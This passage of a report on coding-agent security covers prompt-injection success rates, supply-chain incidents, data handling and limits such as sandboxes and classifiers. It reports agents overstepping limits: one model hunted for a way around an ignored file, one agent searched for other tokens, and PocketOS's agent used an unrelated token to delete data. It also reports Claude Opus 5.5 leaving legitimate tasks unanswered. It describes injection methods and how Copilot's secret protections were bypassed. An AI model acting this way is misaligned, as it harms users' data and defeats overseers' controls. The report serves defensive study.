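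Plugins carry a similar risk, which marketplaces try to limit by tying each plugin to a reviewed version of its code. In September 2026, researchers disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the reviewed version but never checked that the code they received matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

Web pages and MCP servers can threaten any kind of agent, while rules files, set-up steps, package errors and pull requests are mostly a risk for coding tools. Attacks that outlast the session are also mostly a risk for coding tools, because an agent can write a harmful command into a program that the developer runs later.

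### How often do the attacks work?

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how well a poisoned rules file works against two third-party tools. They wrote 314 instructions for harmful actions, such as searching for passwords or creating a user account, and put each one into a rules file. With permission prompts turned off, they asked the agent to reorganize a project according to the rules and recorded the commands it ran. The table shows how many attacks succeeded on a TypeScript project.

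| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically by the tool | 83.4% | Not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) | 41.1% |

Copilot resisted attacks better than Cursor with both Claude and Gemini. But Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor and less vulnerable in Copilot, so the result depended on the combination of model and harness.

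An attack counted as a success if the agent ran even part of the harmful command. When the researchers checked a sample of the successes by hand, about 90% had completed the whole action, so counting partial runs inflates the rates only a little. The tools and models tested are now old, and the rates today are probably much lower.

Blocking the agent's access to the command line would not have solved the problem. In another test, the rules file contained an instruction to put the harmful command into the project's source code. The agent's code contained the harmful pattern in 277 of 314 attempts. Such code can run the next time the developer starts the program, with no permission prompt from the agent.

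*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven tools against four attacks from poisoned MCP servers in November 2025. In one attack, the server offered a tool for adding two numbers, and the tool's description instructed the model to read secret files first and pass their contents along with the numbers. The other three attacks tried to log everything the user did, show a disguised link, and download and run a script.

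Cursor failed all four tests. Cline, an open-source agent, failed only the script test, and Anthropic's desktop app failed none outright. Cursor ran its default models while most of the others ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results do not show that Cursor's harness was the worst.

Claude Code and an open-source assistant called Continue both ran Sonnet 4.5, so comparing them is fairer. Continue blocked the attempt to read secret files, while Claude Code blocked it only partly. Continue displayed the disguised link, although hovering over it revealed the real address. Claude Code was safe from that attack because its terminal could not display such a link.

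### When the danger is in the code

An attacker can also plant harmful code instead of instructions. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added secret-stealing code to files in 20 real projects, then gave Codex ordinary jobs in them. Codex ran GPT-5.4 and could act without approval. They did 1,920 runs, about 480 for each job.

| Job | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
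| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent's task affected how it treated the planted code. When installing one project, it examined the configuration file, noticed a suspicious command and warned the user, but it ran the planted code when asked to run the same project's tests, treating it as part of the test set-up. A developer who ran those tests by hand would also have lost the secret, so this is not only a weakness of models. But developers may give an agent an unfamiliar project without looking at it first.

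Adding security rules made the agent warn more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. GPT-5.4 leaked the secret more often in the Codex harness than in the OpenCode harness, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination tested.

### What attackers try in practice

Hidden attacks on coding agents are rare on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, for text that agents receive but people can't see. They found hidden text aimed at AI in 2,281 of them. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. The search missed attacks in visible text, so the true number is higher.

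Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine attacks named the agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably studied the project's configuration first. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for testing.

Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets, and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by making it report that an issue had passed a security check. The remaining 16 tried to make the agent do something else for the attacker. In one, a user of a small game bot asked for a new command and hid a request to be awarded a million points as well.

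Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on the five models, using simulated tools and one reply per attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, carried out eight (19%) at least in part. The other four carried out none.

Luna followed the instructions in half of the attempts to forge a verdict but in only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Perhaps a false label looks less suspicious than a request for a password. This matters because a project is likely to choose a small, cheap model like Luna for an agent that runs on every new issue.

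### The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

One of the most serious incidents of 2026 began when Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other companies, exposed an access key that Cursor had given it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The incident required no prompt injection.

An attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions that Cursor had shared with Fireworks. Some of the records contained passwords or other credentials, which the attacker used to get into Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it looked like a normal update.

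The copy stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* gives the same number of users. The copy collected information about the user's computer and tried to give the attacker lasting access. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes an attempt to create a hidden remote connection. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) adds that the extension installed a key for remote login.

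Cursor removed the tampered copy, took the marketplace offline and had the attacker's server shut down. It also replaced the stolen credentials, stopped using Fireworks to run models and notified the affected users. An Anthropic employee said the copies on Anthropic's own channels were safe.

Cursor's users had to trust more companies than they probably realized. The extension came from Anthropic, the marketplace from Cursor, and the original leak from a company that many users had never heard of. Choosing the most resistant model would not have made a developer any safer.

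An earlier attack on an extension did target the model. In July 2025, somebody inserted a data-wiping prompt into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding extension, according to a news report that Huang and colleagues cite.

### Three agents that gave away their keys

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University demonstrated that text on GitHub could make three companies' agents reveal their own credentials. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the companies responded.

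Anthropic's security reviewer put the title of each pull request into the model's instructions. Guan wrote a malicious title that made the agent post its keys in a public comment as if they were security findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. Google's agent also posted its key publicly, and Google paid Guan $1,337 for the report.

GitHub protected its Copilot agent in three ways. It removed secrets from the agent's command line, scanned the agent's output for secrets, and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three. The secrets were still in the memory of a related program, where the agent could read them. The scanner missed them once they were encoded, and the agent sent them out by saving its work to GitHub, which the network restriction had to allow. GitHub first called this a known limitation of the design, then reopened the report and paid $500.

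Each of Copilot's protections worked in the simplest case, but none was designed for an agent that would look for a way around it. An attacker normally has to know the target system in detail. If a capable agent is already inside the system, a general request may be enough, because the agent can work out the details.

### Why the tool maker may have to fix it

The tool maker decides which text reaches the model and what the model can do after reading it, so it can often stop an attack without waiting for the supplier to train a more resistant model.

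Microsoft fixed the flaw that fed issues to Copilot automatically. A harness can also prevent an agent from changing its own approval settings, regardless of the model's output. Some weaknesses are entirely in the harness. For example, before version 2.3, Cursor let the agent run certain commands even when the developer's list of allowed commands was empty.

Much of the protection that Huang and colleagues observed came from the model's own refusals. A tool maker that relies on those refusals can also lose them without changing anything itself, if a developer picks a cheaper model from the menu or the supplier reroutes requests to another model.

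A tool maker's fix does not always reach every user. Researchers at Novee Security found that malicious GitHub issues could exploit Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex when projects ran the tools automatically. The tool makers released fixes, but more than 100 public projects had similar configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Those projects' maintainers have to check their settings and reduce their tokens' permissions.

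### Can training or filters stop prompt injection?

The case for training models to resist attacks is much stronger than it was in 2025. Four of the five current models that Nakibly and Babo tested never followed a real attack, and some identified the hidden instruction while completing the legitimate task. Most attackers would probably look for an easier target.

Zero successes in 43 attempts is weak evidence of safety. Even if the 43 were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. The attacks also weren't tailored to the models tested, and a model that resists one wording may follow another. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, rewording the same 20 attacks changed the number of successes from none to 19.

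Attackers can try many wordings. Suppose each has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Resisting an attack can also make an agent less useful. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 tests, which blocked the attack but left the legitimate task undone. It still gave no answer in six cases after the researchers removed the hidden text.

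Filters remove or flag suspicious text before it reaches the model. Removing HTML comments stopped every attack that had worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. But it would not stop Guan's attack on Anthropic's reviewer, which used a visible title, or Mozilla's, which needs no hidden text.

Removing all hidden text would also break some projects. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents, for example by marking a task as taken. They suggest removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it. Checking the author would also help guard against forged notes. Forty-seven of the notes record an approval or a skipped check, and an outsider could copy their format. Nakibly and Babo did not see anyone do this and did not test whether a forged note would work.

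Careful designers therefore assume that some attacks will get past both the model and the filter, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. A sandbox or restricted network access can help. Nakibly and Babo also recommend that agents that read issues have no access to secrets and no unnecessary power to change the project. An agent's verdict should never be enough on its own to pass a security check, because an attacker who can influence the agent can influence its verdict.

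## Where do the code and the secrets go?

When a coding agent reads a file, the text, including any passwords in it, usually goes to the tool maker's servers and then to the company that runs the model. How long those companies keep it depends on the customer's plan and settings, and on which model the developer picks. Developers can list files for the tool to ignore, but the list often applies to only some of the tool's features.

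### From the editor to the model

In the cache example, the agent asked to read the file containing the product lookup. According to the June 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor sends the text of such a file first to its own servers, which build the final prompt and pass it to a model. The harness resends the context in every round, so the company running the model may receive a file dozens of times after the agent reads it once.

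Cursor also caches file contents on its servers for speed. It encrypts them with keys created on the developer's computer, and its servers hold those keys only while handling a request. For cloud agents, which run on Cursor's machines, Cursor stores an encrypted copy of the repository (the project's files) and deletes it when the agent finishes, according to the May 2026 version of Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*.

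The company that hosts the model, and so receives the customer's code, can vary with the customer's plan. In July 2026, GitHub ran Copilot's code completions on Microsoft's Azure cloud for business customers, but on Fireworks AI for free and student accounts.

Fireworks is also the company that exposed Cursor's access key before the attack on Cursor's marketplace. In June, Cursor let Fireworks and two other hosts temporarily store prompts and answers from customers who had turned off its Privacy Mode, to improve performance. That storage may explain why the attacker found session records containing passwords.

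### How a project index works

To find relevant code in a large project, some tools build an *index*, a searchable representation of the whole project. Cursor splits the code into chunks, uploads them and turns each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

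similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about slow product pages becomes (0.9, 0.1), the product lookup becomes (0.8, 0.2) and the login code becomes (0.1, 0.9). The question's similarity is 0.99 to the product lookup and 0.22 to the login code, so the search picks the product lookup.

Cursor's server returns only an obscured file path and line numbers. The editor uses them to fetch the code from the developer's computer and add it to the prompt. Cursor says it discards the uploaded code after computing the embeddings, and keeps the embeddings, paths and line numbers. In May 2025 it stored the embeddings with another company, turbopuffer, according to Willison (2025).

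Cursor also says that nobody can turn the embeddings back into source code. That claim is probably too strong, because embeddings are designed to preserve meaning and are not encryption. Someone who stole an index and had the same embedding model could test guesses about the project, such as whether it contains code similar to a known product's. A stolen index would still reveal much less than stolen code. But building the index sends most of the project through the tool maker's servers, including files that no agent ever needs.

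### The tool that uploaded whole projects

In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab found that the older Grok Build, SpaceX's terminal agent (then separate from Cursor), was sending far more data than its model needed. In a test on a 12 GB project, it sent the model about 192 KB and uploaded 5.1 GiB to a storage service, roughly 27,800 times as much, according to The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026).

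The researcher had planted a file with a unique marker and told the agent not to open it. The agent obeyed, but the upload still included the file, along with the project's full history. The instruction could not have prevented this, because the harness uploaded the data without the model requesting it. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not prevent it either, because that setting only controlled whether SpaceX could train on the data.

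Claude Code and Codex uploaded no such copy in cereblab's tests. According to Willison (2026), one user reported that Grok Build, run in a home directory, uploaded SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers), a password database and personal photos. Nobody has shown that SpaceX trained on any of this material or that its staff read it.

The uploads stopped on 13 July after SpaceX changed a setting on its servers. SpaceX promised to delete the data, turned retention off by default and published the tool's source code. It also said it had respected users' choices to disable data upload. That can be true only if SpaceX meant a different setting from the one cereblab had turned off. The terminal tool now runs on Cursor's harness, so these tests do not show what it sends today.

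Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) points out that deleting the data does not make an exposed password safe again. Users had to replace any credential in the uploaded files, as well as any they had removed long ago that remained in the project's history. The upload did not include files that Git was set to ignore and that had never been in the history.

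### What the published terms allow

| Tool and plan | Does the company train on the customer's code? | What can it keep? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, from 24 April 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Prompts, answers and surrounding code, for training |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | Nothing from prompts in the editor; other prompts for 28 days; usage data for two years |
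| Cursor with Privacy Mode off, June 2026 | It may | Code, prompts and editing actions |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode on, June 2026 | No | Temporary caches, embeddings and copies for cloud agents |
| Zed with the developer's own key | Depends on the model supplier | Depends on the model supplier |

The retention periods for Copilot's business plans come from Microsoft. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced the change for personal plans on 25 March. GitHub can now train on file names, the code around the cursor and how a user moves through a project. It can share this data with Microsoft, but not with outside model suppliers.

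GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is just stored on its site. But if somebody with a personal plan opens that code and uses Copilot, the code sent to the model can become training data. GitHub exempts repositories that belong to its enterprise customers, but a freelancer working on a small client's private project might not have that protection. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use personal plans on university code only with training turned off and written approval.

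Cursor turned Privacy Mode on by default for teams, and administrators could stop members from turning it off, according to the 23 November 2026 version of Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Individual users had to check the setting themselves. Guidance from the UK's environment department, Defra's *Cursor*, says that Privacy Mode allows some encrypted storage for features such as background agents, while an older "legacy" version allows no permanent storage. All these terms date from before Cursor became Grok Build, so customers should check whether SpaceX has changed them.

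The maker of the open-source editor Zed promises that neither it nor its model suppliers will train on customers' code without permission. If developers use their own API keys, it treats data handling as a matter between them and the supplier. In Cursor, developers who use their own keys can have less protection, because Cursor's agreements that suppliers won't keep customers' data don't cover those requests. The requests also still pass through Cursor's servers.

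### What zero retention leaves out

Under a *zero data retention* agreement, a supplier does not store prompts or answers after returning the answer. This greatly reduces what a thief could later steal from the supplier. The code still leaves the developer's computer, and the agreement has several exceptions, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* described in November 2026.

The choice of model is the exception most likely to affect a developer. Copilot users who choose Claude Fable 5.2 accept data retention of at least 30 days, and Anthropic applies the same rule to Fable 5 and 5.1. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic argues that these more capable models could do more harm if misused, and that some misuse shows up only across many requests. A developer who switches from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 may go from no retention to at least 30 days. Under Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*,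 an administrator must approve the Fable models before customers with Privacy Mode on can use them.

Anthropic lets some businesses use these models without data retention for a limited time. It is also introducing a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. The system would make it easier for a bank, for example, to use the strongest models, but the bank would have to protect another copy of its code.

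Some features also require Anthropic to store data. It keeps batch jobs for 29 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Customers with zero retention can still use these features, so a tool maker could lose part of that protection by adding one. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years, whatever the agreement.

The agreement also binds only the companies that signed it. The operator of an MCP server that receives code from the agent can follow its own rules. Customers cannot easily check whether a supplier has kept its promise. By examining network traffic, cereblab could show that Grok Build's uploads reached SpaceX's storage, but not what SpaceX did with them afterwards.

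### How secrets reach the model without an attacker

Suppose a test fails because it cannot connect to the database. The agent opens `.env`, where many projects keep settings and passwords, to check the database's address. The harness adds the whole file to the context, so the password goes to the model supplier along with the address. The password can also reach the supplier without the agent opening the file, if the failing program prints its full connection details in the error message.

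The Grok Build tests confirmed the first route. The researcher put a fake password and API key in a `.env` file. When the agent read the file, the tool sent both to the model without blanking them out. The tool also put them in an archive meant for storage.

Al Hasan and Biswas found leaked secrets in 44 of the 547 incidents they confirmed on GitHub, or 8%. In one, an agent trying to fix a connection error read a local file and sent production secrets to an outside service, which recorded them in its logs. Their category for leaks also includes information leaking between sessions and models repeating sensitive training data, so not all 44 happened this way. Many other leaks probably go unreported because a developer may never notice that a password was in the context.

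Next-edit suggestions can reveal that an editor has already sent a secret to its model. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, editors suggested a secret from a viewed file in between 70% of attempts (Copilot and Zed) and 90% (Cursor). The models could hardly have suggested these secrets without receiving them. In the other attempts, the editor may have sent the secret without suggesting it.

### Why an ignore list covers one feature and not another

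Cursor lets developers list files in `.cursorignore` to keep them away from the AI. Users have repeatedly found that the AI read those files anyway, because Cursor's features read files in different ways and each one has to check the list.

| How the text could reach the model | Does `.cursorignore` stop it? |
|---|---|
| Project index | Yes |
| The agent's file-reading tool | Yes |
| Tab suggestions | Cursor says yes, but a viewed secret has leaked |
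| The agent's search tool | Not always, according to a user |
| A terminal command | Not reliably |
| An MCP tool | Not reliably |
| The developer pastes it into the chat | No |

The file-reading tool is part of the harness, so it can check the requested path against the ignore list and refuse. A terminal command such as `cat .env` starts a separate program that has the developer's own permissions and doesn't check the list. The harness could block commands that mention `.env`, but a script can open the file even if the command doesn't name it. In the forum thread *Security/Privacy issue*, a user reported that a Gemini model acknowledged that a file was on the list and then looked for a way around it. Cursor's *Ignore files* still warned in September 2026 that terminal commands and MCP tools might read ignored files.

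The boundaries also change between versions. A user running a version from February 2026 found that Cursor inconsistently blocked some terminal commands from reading ignored files, while its search tool could still read them (*cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*). In the leak that Lyu and colleagues describe, Cursor had excluded the file from its index, but its Tab feature separately collected recently viewed code.

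An assistant may also be able to read a file that is on an ignore list. Cursor's default ignore list includes `.env`, but a reply in *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore* explained that this list and the project's `.gitignore` applied only to indexing. The agent and Tab could still read the file unless the developer also put it in `.cursorignore`. By September, Cursor described files in `.gitignore` as excluded from everything the AI receives, so it may have fixed this.

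Docker's agent software makes a similar distinction. `.gitignore` hides files from listings and searches, but the agent can still open them by name. A separate list, `.agentsignore`, is for files the agent should not access at all. It also blocks attempts to reach a file by spelling its path differently.

Companies need to know about the gaps in ignore lists before they choose a tool. In *Excluding files from AI*, ManfredKellermann asked whether Cursor could guarantee that ignored files would never reach its servers. The reply was that it could not, which Kellermann had said would be a deal-breaker for the company. It is safer to keep production passwords out of the project folder and give the agent credentials that work only on test data, so that a leak does little harm even if every ignore list fails.

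### What a self-hosted model changes

A company can avoid sending code to a model supplier by running an open-weight model on its own servers. An open-source tool can connect to such a model directly. GitHub says Copilot also accepts a company's own keys for any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, although the feature was still in preview.

A "self-hosted" agent may run only partly on the customer's computers. With Cursor's Self-Hosted Machines, commands run on those computers, but the loop that directs the agent runs in Cursor's cloud. That loop uses the results of the commands to choose the next step, so any code or password in the results still leaves the company.

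Even when the model runs in-house, other features may send code elsewhere. The tool may use a different model for completions, build its index in the cloud or report usage data to its maker. An agent with internet access can also put a secret in a web request or a public commit. The company has to check each of these connections, ideally by watching the network traffic as cereblab did.

Running the model in-house also makes the company responsible for its own logs. If the company logs every prompt to investigate failures, passwords from many projects will gradually accumulate in the logs. An employee who could not open another team's `.env` file might then find its contents there.

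## Which limits on an agent's actions work?

The most reliable limits don't depend on the model's judgement or the developer's attention. A sandbox can block access to a file, and a credential with narrow permissions can prevent a deletion, whatever command the model produces. Permission prompts work much less well because developers approve nearly all of them. A second model that reviews commands automatically catches more of the dangerous ones but still misses some.

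### Requests and enforced limits

A rules file can't enforce the instructions in it. The model usually follows an instruction such as "never touch the production database", but PocketOS's agent broke a rule of this kind. Zed says it added a sandbox to its editor because models are good at following instructions, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

An enforced limit applies to the agent's commands themselves, so it works even if the model forgets the rule, misreads it or obeys an attacker. For example, the operating system can stop those commands from writing outside the project folder. Do and colleagues, who built Code-Kit, also argue that narrowing an agent's tools prevents overreach more effectively than improving its prompts.

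Rules are still worth writing because they take almost no effort and can set requirements that no sandbox can check, such as "ask before you redesign the login page".

### Permission prompts

In principle, a permission prompt can stop any harmful action, even one that nobody anticipated, but Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users, though, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. Perhaps plans need changing more often, or perhaps people read a plan more carefully than they read a command after approving many others.

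Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a practice project where mistakes had no real consequences, so developers protecting their own production systems would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline during the session is more worrying, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

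Developers also rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can work when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a deletion that takes nine seconds finishes before anyone can stop it.

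An *allowlist* lets chosen commands run without an approval prompt. A rule that allows only the project's test command is fairly safe. But many Claude Code users have allowed every command that starts Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can do nearly anything the developer can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit among a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex.

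Even a careful rule can be wrong for a later case. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test, run with simulated users, of an assistant that turned single decisions into general rules. A rule that suited one case did not always suit the next.

Some developers turn the checks off. In Anthropic's 2026 data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them off. A tool that asks for approval before every action can therefore end up less safe than one that asks only about deletions, deployments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

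### Automatic approval by a second model

Several tools now have a second model make most approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The agent can read files and edit the project without review, because the developer can undo those edits. The reviewing model, or *classifier*, checks most other actions, including shell commands the developer has not specifically allowed.

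The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.

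Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in the project's history), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent then receives the reason for the block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the developer.

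Anthropic measured both kinds of error before the launch.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. There were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for overreach could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence as approval from the developer. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite shared history.

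In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a tired person check commands after the classifier would have added very little protection.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work.

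Auto mode did much worse in an outside test, missing 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. The scenarios were deliberately unclear about what the user had permitted, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about ordinary work. But it is consistent with Anthropic's own finding that the classifier is bad at judging consent.

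Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review, OpenAI's version for Codex, stopped 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. It reviews only actions that would otherwise wait for a person, and turning it on does not loosen the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

A second model helps most when the agent's own model is easier to fool. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Codex's second model, Auto-review, reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to about 6%. Auto mode reduced the average rate on the Claude models from 0.09% to zero, but there was little room to improve. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

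Cursor runs its classifier on small models from other companies, normally Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the fallback. A third-party tool can therefore depend on outside suppliers for its safety check as well as its agent. An administrator who blocks Haiku may accidentally disable the check, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode lead to an interruption, but this measures convenience, not how many dangerous actions get through. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the classifier "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

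Anthropic gives similar advice about its own classifier. It calls auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every command carefully. It still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when they involve important changes to production.

### What a miss rate means over a year

Suppose a team's agents run 2,000 commands a week, and one in 5,000 would destroy something valuable. The number of destructive commands in a year is:

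2,000 × 52 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 21

If a classifier misses 17% of them, 21 × 0.17 ≈ 3.5 get through.

| Limits in place | Destructive commands that do damage each year |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| A person who catches 13.6% | 18 |
| A classifier that misses 17% | 3 or 4 |
| The same classifier, plus limits that make nine in ten of these commands harmless | About one every three years |

The last row assumes that the classifier is no worse at catching commands that are still dangerous under the other limits than at catching dangerous commands in general. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would block about eight harmless commands a week, which is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

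The rate of one in 5,000 is illustrative and probably high for most teams. In the published session logs described earlier, damage that was hard to reverse occurred about once in 1,900 sessions. At 59 commands per session, this team would have about one such incident a year. Even one is too many if it destroys the customer database, so the team needs limits that work when the classifier fails.

### Sandboxes on the developer's machine

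A sandbox limits a command and every program that the command starts, which an allowlist can't do. Once an approved command starts another program, the tool can no longer monitor or control what that program does, according to NVIDIA's security guidance.

By default, commands in Cursor's sandbox can change files in the project and temporary folders but almost nowhere else. They can't alter some sensitive settings, and they can connect only to websites on a list, mostly package registries and other services for developers. A command that needs more access goes to the classifier. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, is not on the list, so the current default would have kept the agent's request from running in the sandbox and sent it for review.

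Sandboxes also make agents interrupt users less often. In Cursor, sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to Haugland (2026), *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. In Claude Code, a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The two tools had different prompts to begin with, so these figures don't show that one sandbox is better.

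OpenAI reports that in a typical set of 10,000 Codex actions at the company, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the developer, but the Auto-review classifier approved 713 of them. The agent found another approach after four of the seven refusals, so only three actions reached a person.

The main drawback is that some legitimate commands fail. Haugland's team found that agents repeatedly retried a blocked command because they had no information about why it had failed. When the team changed the harness to report which limit had blocked the command, the agents recovered much better. Developers may also have to add each new service the project needs to the list of allowed sites.

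A sandbox protects only what its settings cover:

- **Reading:** Cursor's agent can by default read files outside the project without asking. Since October 2026, developers have been able to require approval for this.
- **The project itself:** the agent needs to change project files, so it can also damage them. Cursor has a separate setting that stops the agent from deleting files automatically.
- **Other tools:** Zed's sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not MCP servers, extensions or the developer's own terminal.
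- **Allowed sites:** permission to contact a service may include permission to upload files to it. Anthropic changed how it handles such lists after an outsider reported a leak through an allowed address.

Sandboxes are most valuable when a request looks legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks actions against the user's request is little help in this case, because the request included sending the credentials. Blocking access to the credentials or to the outside address would have prevented the leak.

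Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, trusts fixed limits on file and network access far more than a model's judgement. That seems right for anything the limits can cover. But a sandbox applies the same limits whether or not the developer wanted a particular file rewritten, so a classifier is still useful for the actions the sandbox has to allow.

### Cloud machines

A tool can also run the whole agent on a separate virtual machine in the cloud. Cursor's cloud agents work this way and never ask for approval. A bad command can't reach the developer's laptop, and the tool maker can discard the machine afterwards.

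A cloud sandbox does not protect anything the agent can reach over the internet. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, warns that its sandboxes can contact the open internet by default. If a developer gives a cloud agent a token that can delete production data, the agent can still delete that data from inside the sandbox. Teams should therefore restrict the sandbox's network access and give the agent only the credentials that the task needs.

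Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security software. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The security software could detect that the virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Administrators can export records of events afterwards, but that is slower than live monitoring.

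### Credentials and access to production

A narrow credential limits the damage from any mistake, including one that the model, the classifier and the developer all miss. An agent fixing the shop's cache bug might need to read the product table in staging. If its credential allows nothing else, the production database will reject a deletion however the agent words the command.

Giving an agent a narrow credential doesn't help much if it can also read a broader one. Anthropic describes an agent that got an authentication error and began searching settings files for other tokens. PocketOS's agent also found and used a token unrelated to its task. Broader credentials must be stored where the agent can't read them. In Claude Cowork, they stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a limited token for one session.

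A short token lifetime mainly protects against theft. If a token expires after an hour, a copy left in a log is soon useless. A short lifetime would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took seconds.

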